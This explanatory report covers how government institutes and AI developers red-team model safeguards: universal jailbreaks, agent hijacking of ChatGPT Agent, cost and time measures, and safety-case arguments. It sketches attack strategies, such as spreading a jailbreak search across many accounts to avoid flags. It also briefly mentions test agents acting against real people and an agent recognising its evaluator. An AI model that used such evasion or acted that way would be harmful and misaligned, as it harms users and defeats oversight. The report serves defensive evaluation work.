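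AISI did only part of the testing. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards, as well as work with other outside partners. It doesn't say how many hours AISI spent.

### CAISI and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on a different danger, that an outsider could take over someone else's AI agent. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the testers learn how its parts fitted together before they attacked the released product.

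The testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent during that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The victim of such an attack is the user, so the finding is little evidence of whether ChatGPT Agent would refuse to help a malicious user.

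CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the company's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, though CyberScoop attributes this view to OpenAI's engineers. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an outsider uses misleading content to redirect an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

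OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of receiving CAISI's report. That speed is more realistic for a software flaw than for a weak classifier, because engineers can often correct a specific piece of code in hours, while a classifier may need new examples, more training and another check for false positives. A developer can also stop a combined attack by repairing just one of the flaws it depends on, so the quick fix does not mean that OpenAI solved agent hijacking in general.

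### Government tests of the 2026 models

OpenAI described GPT-5.5's safeguards as its strongest so far in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model on 23 April. The next day, it added more information about the safeguards for software developers' access.

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder.

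OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and may have fixed the weakness completely. But AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the two sides completed every step of the cycle except the last.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company tested the safeguards more intensively than for any previous release. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. People inside and outside the company also searched for weaknesses, and OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again.

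The card has a section on AISI's tests of the safeguards. AISI also contributed to the parts on the model's alignment and on how easily people can monitor its reasoning. CAISI has no section of its own.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, as they generate an answer, much as Anthropic's probe does. It also made Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Much of this increase could come from a wider safety margin, and OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can hinder harmless users. It lets them retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

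In its summary of these changes, OpenAI does not connect them to particular findings. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 may have prompted some of them, but the company could also have planned them because GPT-5.6 was more capable.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The improvement may be smaller on new jailbreaks if OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks similar to those in the tests.

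OpenAI also used internal and external red teams and regression tests on known jailbreaks. It made Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and gave its monitors more context for checking those accounts.

AISI's December results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra make effective safeguards more important, but they do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

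At least two more developers have expanded their work with AISI. AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's newer classifiers, but AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch in September 2026. AISI could still have tested the public model, Fable 5.1, after its release, but without the less restricted version that makes jailbreaks easier to interpret.

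### Too little time and the wrong version

Several rounds of testing can take months. OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 lasted about three months and produced roughly one report a week. At that rate, testers would file about four reports in the 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows for the government's early access to a model. They might work faster at the beginning, when the easiest weaknesses remain. But a month leaves little time for a developer to carry out a redesign like Anthropic's and test it thoroughly.

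The system may also change after the test. Its protection depends on the model, the classifiers, their thresholds and the software that connects them, and a change to any of these can create a new weakness or remove an old one. Test results are therefore weaker evidence about a changed system than about the one tested, even if both use the same model name.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" of the version and configuration that ran. If someone discovers an error months later, the tester can work out which results it affected. The commentary gives the example of Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Irregular found that incidents its customers had disclosed separately came from the same problem in one of its test scenarios.

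### Mistakes in the tests themselves

A flawed test environment can give a misleading result, as happened in AISI's December cyber test. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the simulated network without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the task easier than intended, but AISI disclosed the mistake, so readers can allow for it.

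In an incident that AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed in August, agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations. AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October, and the UK's AI minister said that month that AISI was testing the newest models.

Even a secure and correctly configured test may measure the wrong things. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single prompts and refusal rates can miss problems that appear as a conversation develops. A model may respond safely at first and then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. This criticism applies to one of Anthropic's own claims about Fable 5, which was based on a partner's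 single-message test.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. If recognising a tester made a model more likely to refuse, the test would overstate how well the model resists real attackers. AISI was studying what an agent could discover about its surroundings, not whether it refused requests, so this effect on safeguard tests remains only a possibility.

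### Who tells the public

Both September 2025 accounts came from the companies whose safeguards the institutes tested. In a short statement the next day, the AI Security Institute called the collaboration successful, confirmed that it had received in-depth access, and directed readers to the companies' posts. It did not list the weaknesses itself or say how many the companies had fixed.

OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. It probably represents that view fairly, since AISI could easily have objected. Selective reporting is a greater risk. A developer is likely to describe the weaknesses it has fixed and leave out those it has not, partly because publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. Readers therefore can't tell how many problems remain.

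Outside evidence is limited. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that in his experience commercial models have become harder to jailbreak with each release. His experience is consistent with the companies' accounts, but one researcher's experience can't show that a particular repair worked.

CAISI's tests are even harder to assess from outside. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards CAISI would use. Without published standards, customers who hear from a developer that CAISI tested its model cannot tell how difficult the test was or what would have counted as a failure.

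AISI published more of its own findings in 2026. It reported that a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had succeeded and that it had been unable to verify the final safeguards, both of which OpenAI had reason to play down.

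## Measuring how hard a safeguard is to break

Skilled testers get past almost every safeguard, so the useful things to measure are how much effort the bypass took and how much it let them do. Developers and government institutes measure these in several ways, and a safeguard can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### The share of attacks that succeed

The simplest measure is the success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If testers send 1,000 trick questions to the chatbot that must not give away the endings of detective novels, and it reveals an ending 30 times, the success rate is 3%. Raconteur reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which about 3.4% succeeded.

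Those attempts broke all 22 models despite the low success rate. An attacker can abandon methods that fail and keep using one that works. When 3% of attempts succeed, a safeguard is therefore far weaker if 3% of methods work every time than if every method works 3% of the time. In the first case, the attacker needs to find only one working method, while in the second they have to start again with each new question.

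The rate also depends on which attacks the testers choose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI's classifiers may stop some attacks that the model doesn't refuse. It could be higher if the attacker has a method OpenAI didn't test.

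### Time to a universal jailbreak

AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to the problem an attacker faces, because someone planning an attack needs a method that keeps working.

The UK government (2025) describes AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. In these tests, AISI's experts posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that each developer's policy forbids. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

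AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The figure of 40 is imprecise because it rests on one measurement per system. If two safeguards were equally strong and an expert had a constant chance of success in every minute of work, the later one would still take at least 40 times as long to break in about one of every 41 comparisons. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. AISI also picked this pair to illustrate progress. The change in the kind of attack is better evidence than the number, since anyone could have looked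 up the first weakness but the second required original work.

Progress has been uneven. AISI found that some very recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak. Developers often build a classifier for a single subject, and a subject is easier to block if it has few harmless uses.

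AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. In AISI's comparison, models' general ability, measured by their scores on graduate-level science questions, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can decode disguised messages that its weaker classifier can't.

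In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Although that is less than the seven hours in the earlier report, it may well be an improvement, because the earlier test concerned biology, which developers usually defend best. One measurement is also weak evidence of the average time. If the chance of success is constant, one success after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from about 1.6 to nearly 240 hours.

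### The price of a jailbreak

Researchers at FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, measured effort in dollars instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the leading models of four companies in July 2026. The researchers combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from publicly known jailbreaks, into 1,500 complete methods. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

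Timm and colleagues tried every method on eight requests in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. If a method worked on at least half of the requests in a subject, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed that round, on the full set of 72. They called a method universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set, or 54 requests, in any one subject.

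| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random methods | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert methods | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in any one subject |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in any one subject |

The cost estimate has three main parts:

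cost ≈ price per attempt × methods tried before one works × attempts per method

Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer real options than ten different ideas. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. When they varied their assumptions, the ranking of the models stayed the same.

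The estimate depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's methods were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An experienced attacker would therefore pay much less than the table suggests.

A newer release isn't always safer. The expert had ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects, the expert had about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

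### Breadth and quality of the answers

Evaluators have no standard threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". FAR.AI requires success on 54 of 72 requests. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. Anthropic's researchers counted a bypass as serious if it drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Any such threshold can exclude attacks that would still be very useful to an attacker, such as a method that worked on 53 of FAR.AI's 72 requests.

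Testers also have to decide whether each answer is harmful. FAR.AI used an automated grader and compared its judgements with human judgements of 600 answers. After a second review of the disagreements, FAR.AI found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

These errors matter because the threshold is so high. If the grader missed answers at the same rate in the main test, a method that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fail to qualify. In biology the grader missed a third of successful jailbreaks, so even a method that worked every time would score about 67% on average. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it can't fully explain it, since the grader passed ten for Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues accept that they may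 have missed jailbreaks but don't think the errors changed the ranking.

FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Some bypasses Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4 greatly reduced the model's accuracy, but developers probably can't rely on this loss of accuracy. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

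An accurate answer may be useless to a novice who can't follow it, so AISI warns against treating its measurements of compliance as measurements of risk.

### No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours

A team that attacks a safeguard for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak can use that result to calculate how weak the safeguard might still be.

Let *p* be the chance of finding a universal jailbreak in any one hour, and assume that it never changes. The chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this result a 5% event:

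(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.003

If *p* were higher than three divided by the number of trials, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues used it to calculate their figure of $14,200.

An attacker who works for *t* hours has a chance of success of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. The table below gives this chance at the upper bound, along with a more moderate estimate of *t* / (1,000 + *t*). The moderate estimate treats every value of *p* as equally plausible before the test, then averages the chance of success over all values of *p*, weighted by how plausible each is after the test.

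| Hours the attacker spends | Chance of success at the upper bound | Moderate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 500 | 78% | 33% |

A thousand hours of testing without a success cannot rule out a one-in-four chance that someone breaks the safeguard in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. To lower the upper bound on the chance that a 100-hour attack succeeds to 1%, the team would need about 30,000 hours without one, which is a year's work for about 15 people.

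Anthropic said in June 2026 that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.001 per hour. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success in 100 hours and 39% in 500.

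These calculations treat all hours as equally valuable, which they aren't. If only 50 of the 1,000 hours came from people skilled enough to find a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on their success rate would be 3 in 50, or 0.06 per hour. An equally skilled attacker could then have a more than 99% chance of finding one in 100 hours, so the 1,000-hour total would be almost no evidence of how well the safeguard resists the most dangerous attackers.

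Hours spent attacking a safeguard are not independent. Ten colleagues who share a favourite approach may all fail for the same reason. And if a particular jailbreak takes 200 hours of preparation, 1,000 people who each spend one hour won't find it, though one person who spends 200 hours might. Some of the hours may have gone into attacking an early prototype that the developer later replaced. Repairs should make the final version stronger than the prototype, but they can introduce new weaknesses that the earlier testing didn't cover.

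Automation makes hours a poor measure of how hard a safeguard is to break, because a program can try thousands of variations unattended. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before launch, and it plans to continue the search for as long as the model is in use. Attackers can automate too, although few could afford a search on that scale. They may soon get more help from AI models. The Jakarta Post reports that in AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra carried out original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen a model do before.

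### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many safety tests use a fixed list of attacks because it is easy to run and makes models easy to compare. But developers can train their safeguards on those attacks or similar ones, and the model's score then improves much more than its resistance to new attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have already blocked the exact versions.

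A person also learns from each refusal. If the chatbot won't name the murderer but freely discusses the victim's will, a persistent questioner will ask more about the will. The questions on a fixed list don't change in response to the chatbot's answers.

GPT-5.5 did very differently on the two kinds of test. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 methods was universal against it, while AISI's experts broke its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test, which might explain some of the difference if the update worked. But FAR.AI had also deliberately left out every method that adapts to the model's answers, and these are among the most powerful. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test does not make a model secure. They present it as a minimum standard, and a fixed test works well for that because a model that fails it is easy to break.

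OpenAI says that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its outside red teams had found and confirmed. This result has the same limitation, because a new team might try different attacks.

Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its main jailbreak benchmark with one in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates over a conversation. The new benchmark reports the worst case instead of an average, which is a better measure because a real attacker would choose the most effective strategy. The strategies come from earlier red-teaming exercises, so the benchmark may miss approaches that nobody tried in them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran this test on the model without its classifiers, so the result measures only one layer of the defence and probably understates the protection of the finished product.

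OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra tests the model with known jailbreaks and new automated attacks, and concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't report how much time or money breaking Astra took, so readers can't compare this result with AISI's.

### The flags an attack raises

In February 2026, AISI announced that automated attacks had produced universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. These attacks can take thousands of messages, as a New York Times article in The Star described, and raise many flags.

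Measuring only the hours needed to break a safeguard ignores how likely the attack is to be detected. One expert might break a safeguard in six hours with 20 careful messages, and another in the same time with 5,000 automated ones. If each message had a 1% chance of being flagged, the first expert would have an 82% chance of raising no flags, while the second would raise about 50.

The developer can stop the second attacker only by noticing the flags in time. A finished jailbreak may raise no flags when used, so the developer's best chance to catch the attacker is during the search. But the attacker can divide the search among many accounts. With 5,000 messages spread over 1,000 accounts, about 950 would never raise a flag, and nearly all the rest would raise just one. A developer that looked at each account separately would see nothing unusual, so its monitoring has to connect similar flags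 across accounts.

Testers could make their results much more informative by reporting the number of messages and flags as well as the hours spent. A jailbreak that takes two hours and raises 500 flags may be less dangerous than one that takes 20 hours and raises none.

### The price in false positives

A chatbot that refuses every question is impossible to jailbreak, but it is also useless. Evaluators should therefore measure both a safeguard's robustness and its false positives, which are the harmless requests it blocks.

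Scale AI points out that safety tests rarely balance resistance to jailbreaks against unnecessary refusals, and that researchers often test the two separately. A developer can then improve its jailbreak score by lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests, without making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The fairest way to compare two safeguards would be to set them to block the same share of harmless requests and then measure how long each takes to break.

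Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, were both blocking many harmless requests at the time. Fable 5 still blocked almost all biology requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards were much stricter than those of earlier models. This caution may explain some of their robustness, but probably not all of it, because the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every method.

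### Testers compared with real attackers

Some features of a government test make a safeguard look weaker than it is. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and ignore the company's account bans, which a criminal can't do. AISI's experts are also much better at breaking safeguards than most people who would try it.

Other features of a test make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A test lasts weeks, while a popular model stays available for months. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a tiny fraction of them could outnumber any red team. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours on average. A 1,000-hour test would miss it about 90% of the time. If 1,000 equally skilled hobbyists each spent ten hours looking, they would have a 63% chance of finding it. Most hobbyists are less skilled than the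 testers, but only one of them has to publish a working method for everyone else to use it.

The larger bias depends on the attacker. For a lone novice with one account, a figure of six expert hours almost certainly understates the difficulty, and the novice may never succeed. For an online community, or a state that can pay specialists for a year, a test that found nothing in 1,000 hours may make the safeguard look much stronger than it is. Expert hours are most reliable for comparing safeguards that similar teams have tested with similar access, but they poorly predict when someone will break a safeguard after release.

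### Whether full robustness is possible

Nobody has shown that a useful language model can resist every jailbreak. Testing could never prove it, since even 30,000 hours without a success only lowers the upper bound on the rate at which testers find jailbreaks. Anthropic doubts that perfect resistance is currently possible, and when it released Fable 5, it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aimed to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find.

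AISI's record supports this caution, as it had broken every system it tested up to the end of 2025. Fable 5 may be the first exception, because AISI was among the testers who had found no universal jailbreak by June 2026. But they tested it in the few weeks before launch, and might have found one with more time.

Some researchers have become more optimistic that safeguards can be robust in practice. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as having worked on this kind of problem for a decade. It says that until recently he doubted developers could build effective defences against people trying to do as much harm as possible. FAR.AI now describes the strongest safeguards as imperfect but much more robust than earlier ones, and credits the improvement to more than a year of repeated testing and repair.

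Partial robustness also has limited value if only some companies achieve it. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try another model, and in July 2026 FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $58 to find. AISI expects a given level of ability to become cheaper to develop, so that less careful developers will eventually offer it even if every leading company has caught up on safeguards. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare.

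## Judging whether the safeguards are enough

After testing, the developer has to decide whether to release the model. A result such as experts needing seven hours of work to find a universal jailbreak doesn't settle this, because nobody has established how many hours would be enough. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, how they compare between models, or how they should strengthen as models improve.

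### AISI's five steps

AISI proposed a procedure in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps, which would apply to the detective-novel chatbot as follows:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users ("don't ask for endings") into a requirement for the safeguards ("prevent users from learning endings"). It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions about them, such as a reader with one account and a free weekend.
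2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop a person with access from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers out altogether, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. AISI leaves out protection against theft of the model.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red teams, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks. Outside organisations should collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
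4. **Plan reassessment.** New jailbreaks will appear after release, so the developer decides in advance how it will keep checking.
5. **Justify sufficiency.** The developer combines the evidence and the plan into an argument that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI recommends showing this argument to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

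A developer that writes down its requirement before testing can't easily lower it after a bad result. But the AI Security Institute sets no pass mark, so two developers with identical test results could follow all five steps and make opposite decisions. The institute acknowledged this problem in a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where it asked what thresholds a developer should set for a given level of risk.

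### The example safety case

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, researchers from AISI, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and other institutions wrote out the full argument a hypothetical developer might make that its safeguards are enough (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). In the example, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm as more than two weeks of work.

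| Claim | What the developer argues | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | With safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm than a threshold, T | The claims below |
| C1 | The assistant could exceed T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| C2.1 | The developer will correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month | The developer's own policies |
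| C2.2 | The tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead | Red-teaming and a model of attackers' behaviour |
| C2.3 | That estimate is below T | The calculation |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The evidence for C2.2 begins with a set of harmful requests that represent the chosen route to harm. The people who build the safeguards never see these requests. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after each hour. An answer scores 1 if it is as helpful as a helpful-only model's answer, and less if it is vaguer.

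The developer measures account bans separately. Whenever the red-teamers would have lost an account, it adds time to their totals instead of banning them, because a ban would interrupt the test. Another team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

All this produces an estimate of how long an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues then calculate the risk:

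risk per year = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and compares the difference with T. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which must be a slip.)

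The safeguards affect the result by changing *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers and can make use of *Q* a day. With an unprotected assistant, this takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then:

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

With the safeguards, an attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success. This reduces risk because some attackers will have given up by then.

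### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 64 people start an attempt each year, and every two months half of those still trying give up. The work takes 12 months without the assistant, four months with an unprotected version of it, and eight months with the safeguards in place. One in 100 people who finish the work succeeds, and each success kills 1,000 people.

| Situation | Months of work | People who last that long | Successful attacks per year | Expected deaths per year |
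|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Unprotected assistant | 4 | 16 | 0.16 | 160 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 8 | 4 | 0.04 | 40 |

The assistant adds 150 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 30 with them. If the threshold T were 50 added deaths a year, the developer could release the assistant only with the safeguards.

Changing one input at a time shows how fragile this conclusion is.

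| Change | Deaths per year that the safeguarded assistant adds |
|---|---|
| No change | 30 |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the deaths per success | 60 |
| The safeguards add two months instead of four | 70 |
| Attackers are twice as patient (half give up every four months) | 80 |
| A public jailbreak removes the delay completely | 150 |

A jailbreak that removes the delay has the largest effect. Among errors of a factor of two, the one that matters most is in the estimate of attackers' patience, which a developer has almost no way to measure. However, no change in patience could raise the result above about 95 added deaths a year, because very patient attackers would finish without the assistant too. The number of attempts has no such limit on its effect, and if it were ten times as high, the assistant would add 300 deaths a year.

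The result also depends on what else attackers can use. If a competitor's poorly protected model let people finish in eight months, the risk without this assistant would already be 40 deaths a year, and the assistant would add no further risk.

Four months of full-time work is about 640 hours. AISI's experts needed about seven hours to break the better defended of the two systems in its 2025 comparison. If seven hours were the whole delay, the assistant in this example would add about 148 deaths a year, barely fewer than with no safeguards. To get below T, the developer would need account bans and rapid repairs that add months of delay, or good evidence that novices are far slower than experts.

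### Updating the estimate after release

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working for as long as the assistant is available. Its members would invent jailbreaks and look for others on social media and black markets, and the developer would rerun the calculation with each new result. If the forecast rose towards T, the developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

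The one-month limit for a developer to act was arbitrary, but a simulation of a bad case tested whether it was short enough. In it, a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold T, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. With those settings, a developer that acted within a month would be in time.

### How well the premises hold

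Nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number is fixed each year and that the assistant doesn't affect it. But a capable assistant or a famous jailbreak might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say the developer can choose values that overstate the risk. This is a good answer for one or two inputs, but the overestimates multiply. Doubling the attempts, the damage and the chance of success in the worked example would raise the result from 30 to 240, and the developer would withhold a model that might be safe. They recognise that overcautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily, and they leave the question of how much caution is right to future research.

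The red team may not resemble real attackers either. Clymer and colleagues therefore want its members to be more skilled than the average novice, with at least the same information and resources. The developer should pay them well for success, replace those who do badly, and hire no one who owns its shares. Red-teamers can't commit crimes such as using a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate how much time such crimes would save an attacker.

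These are sensible rules, but a novice can also use a jailbreak that someone more skilled has published. The proposed remedy is to reward people who report jailbreaks, and to buy jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for a novice. That should catch many openly circulated methods, but not those that a small group keeps to itself.

The restriction to novices is a more serious limitation. Claim C1 rules out any other significant source of risk, and that would be hard to defend if the model could help trained scientists or a state weapons programme. A developer worried about those attackers would need a separate safety case, with a different red team and much larger budgets.

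Large-scale attacks are also too rare to check the estimate against. In the worked example, the safeguarded assistant is associated with 0.04 successful attacks a year and the unprotected one with 0.16, so the chance of a decade without an attack is 67% with safeguards and 20% without them. Ten years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the safeguards were working, and by then the assistant would be long obsolete. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right as long as the developer uses the calculation to find the inputs that matter most and doesn't treat its result as a measurement.

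Jailbreaks that spread quickly are a problem mainly when the harm is quick too. A month's delay in responding may be acceptable if an attack takes a novice several months to prepare, but it is far too long if someone could use a jailbreak to write ransomware in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast-moving threats as an open question, so their argument suits biological weapons much better than most cyberattacks.

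### Google DeepMind's stress tests

Google DeepMind takes a less numerical approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't help an attacker enough to matter, even without safeguards. If the model could help that much, the developer needs a red-teamed case, which argues that the safeguards are strong enough.

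For a red-teamed case, the developer writes out its argument and identifies the assumptions it depends on. One assumption might be that the classifiers detect anyone who asks about a particular stage of making a biological weapon. The red team then looks for situations where that assumption fails. If it finds one, the developer either repairs the safeguard or checks whether the argument still holds without the assumption.

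Shah and colleagues expect real attackers to put in more effort than a red team, so they give the red team advantages. Its members may know exactly how the safeguards work, or face classifiers with looser thresholds. The red team should also be independent of the people who built the safeguards, because otherwise it may share their blind spots. The tests cover ordinary requests, theft of the model, and services that let customers retrain it.

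This method can expose a bad argument, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is meant to relate the two. The two approaches would work well together, because a developer could use the uplift model to identify the most important assumptions and then have a red team attack them.

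DeepMind's published method is also little evidence of how carefully the company applies it. The commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* was written when developers had only recently begun to rely on safeguards against biological misuse. It found decent published evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, though not a complete safety case. DeepMind's report at the time contained almost no information about its safeguards.

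### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Even a sound safety case applies only to the system it describes. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, rather than misuse, but the review is a useful test of what outsiders can learn from a published argument.

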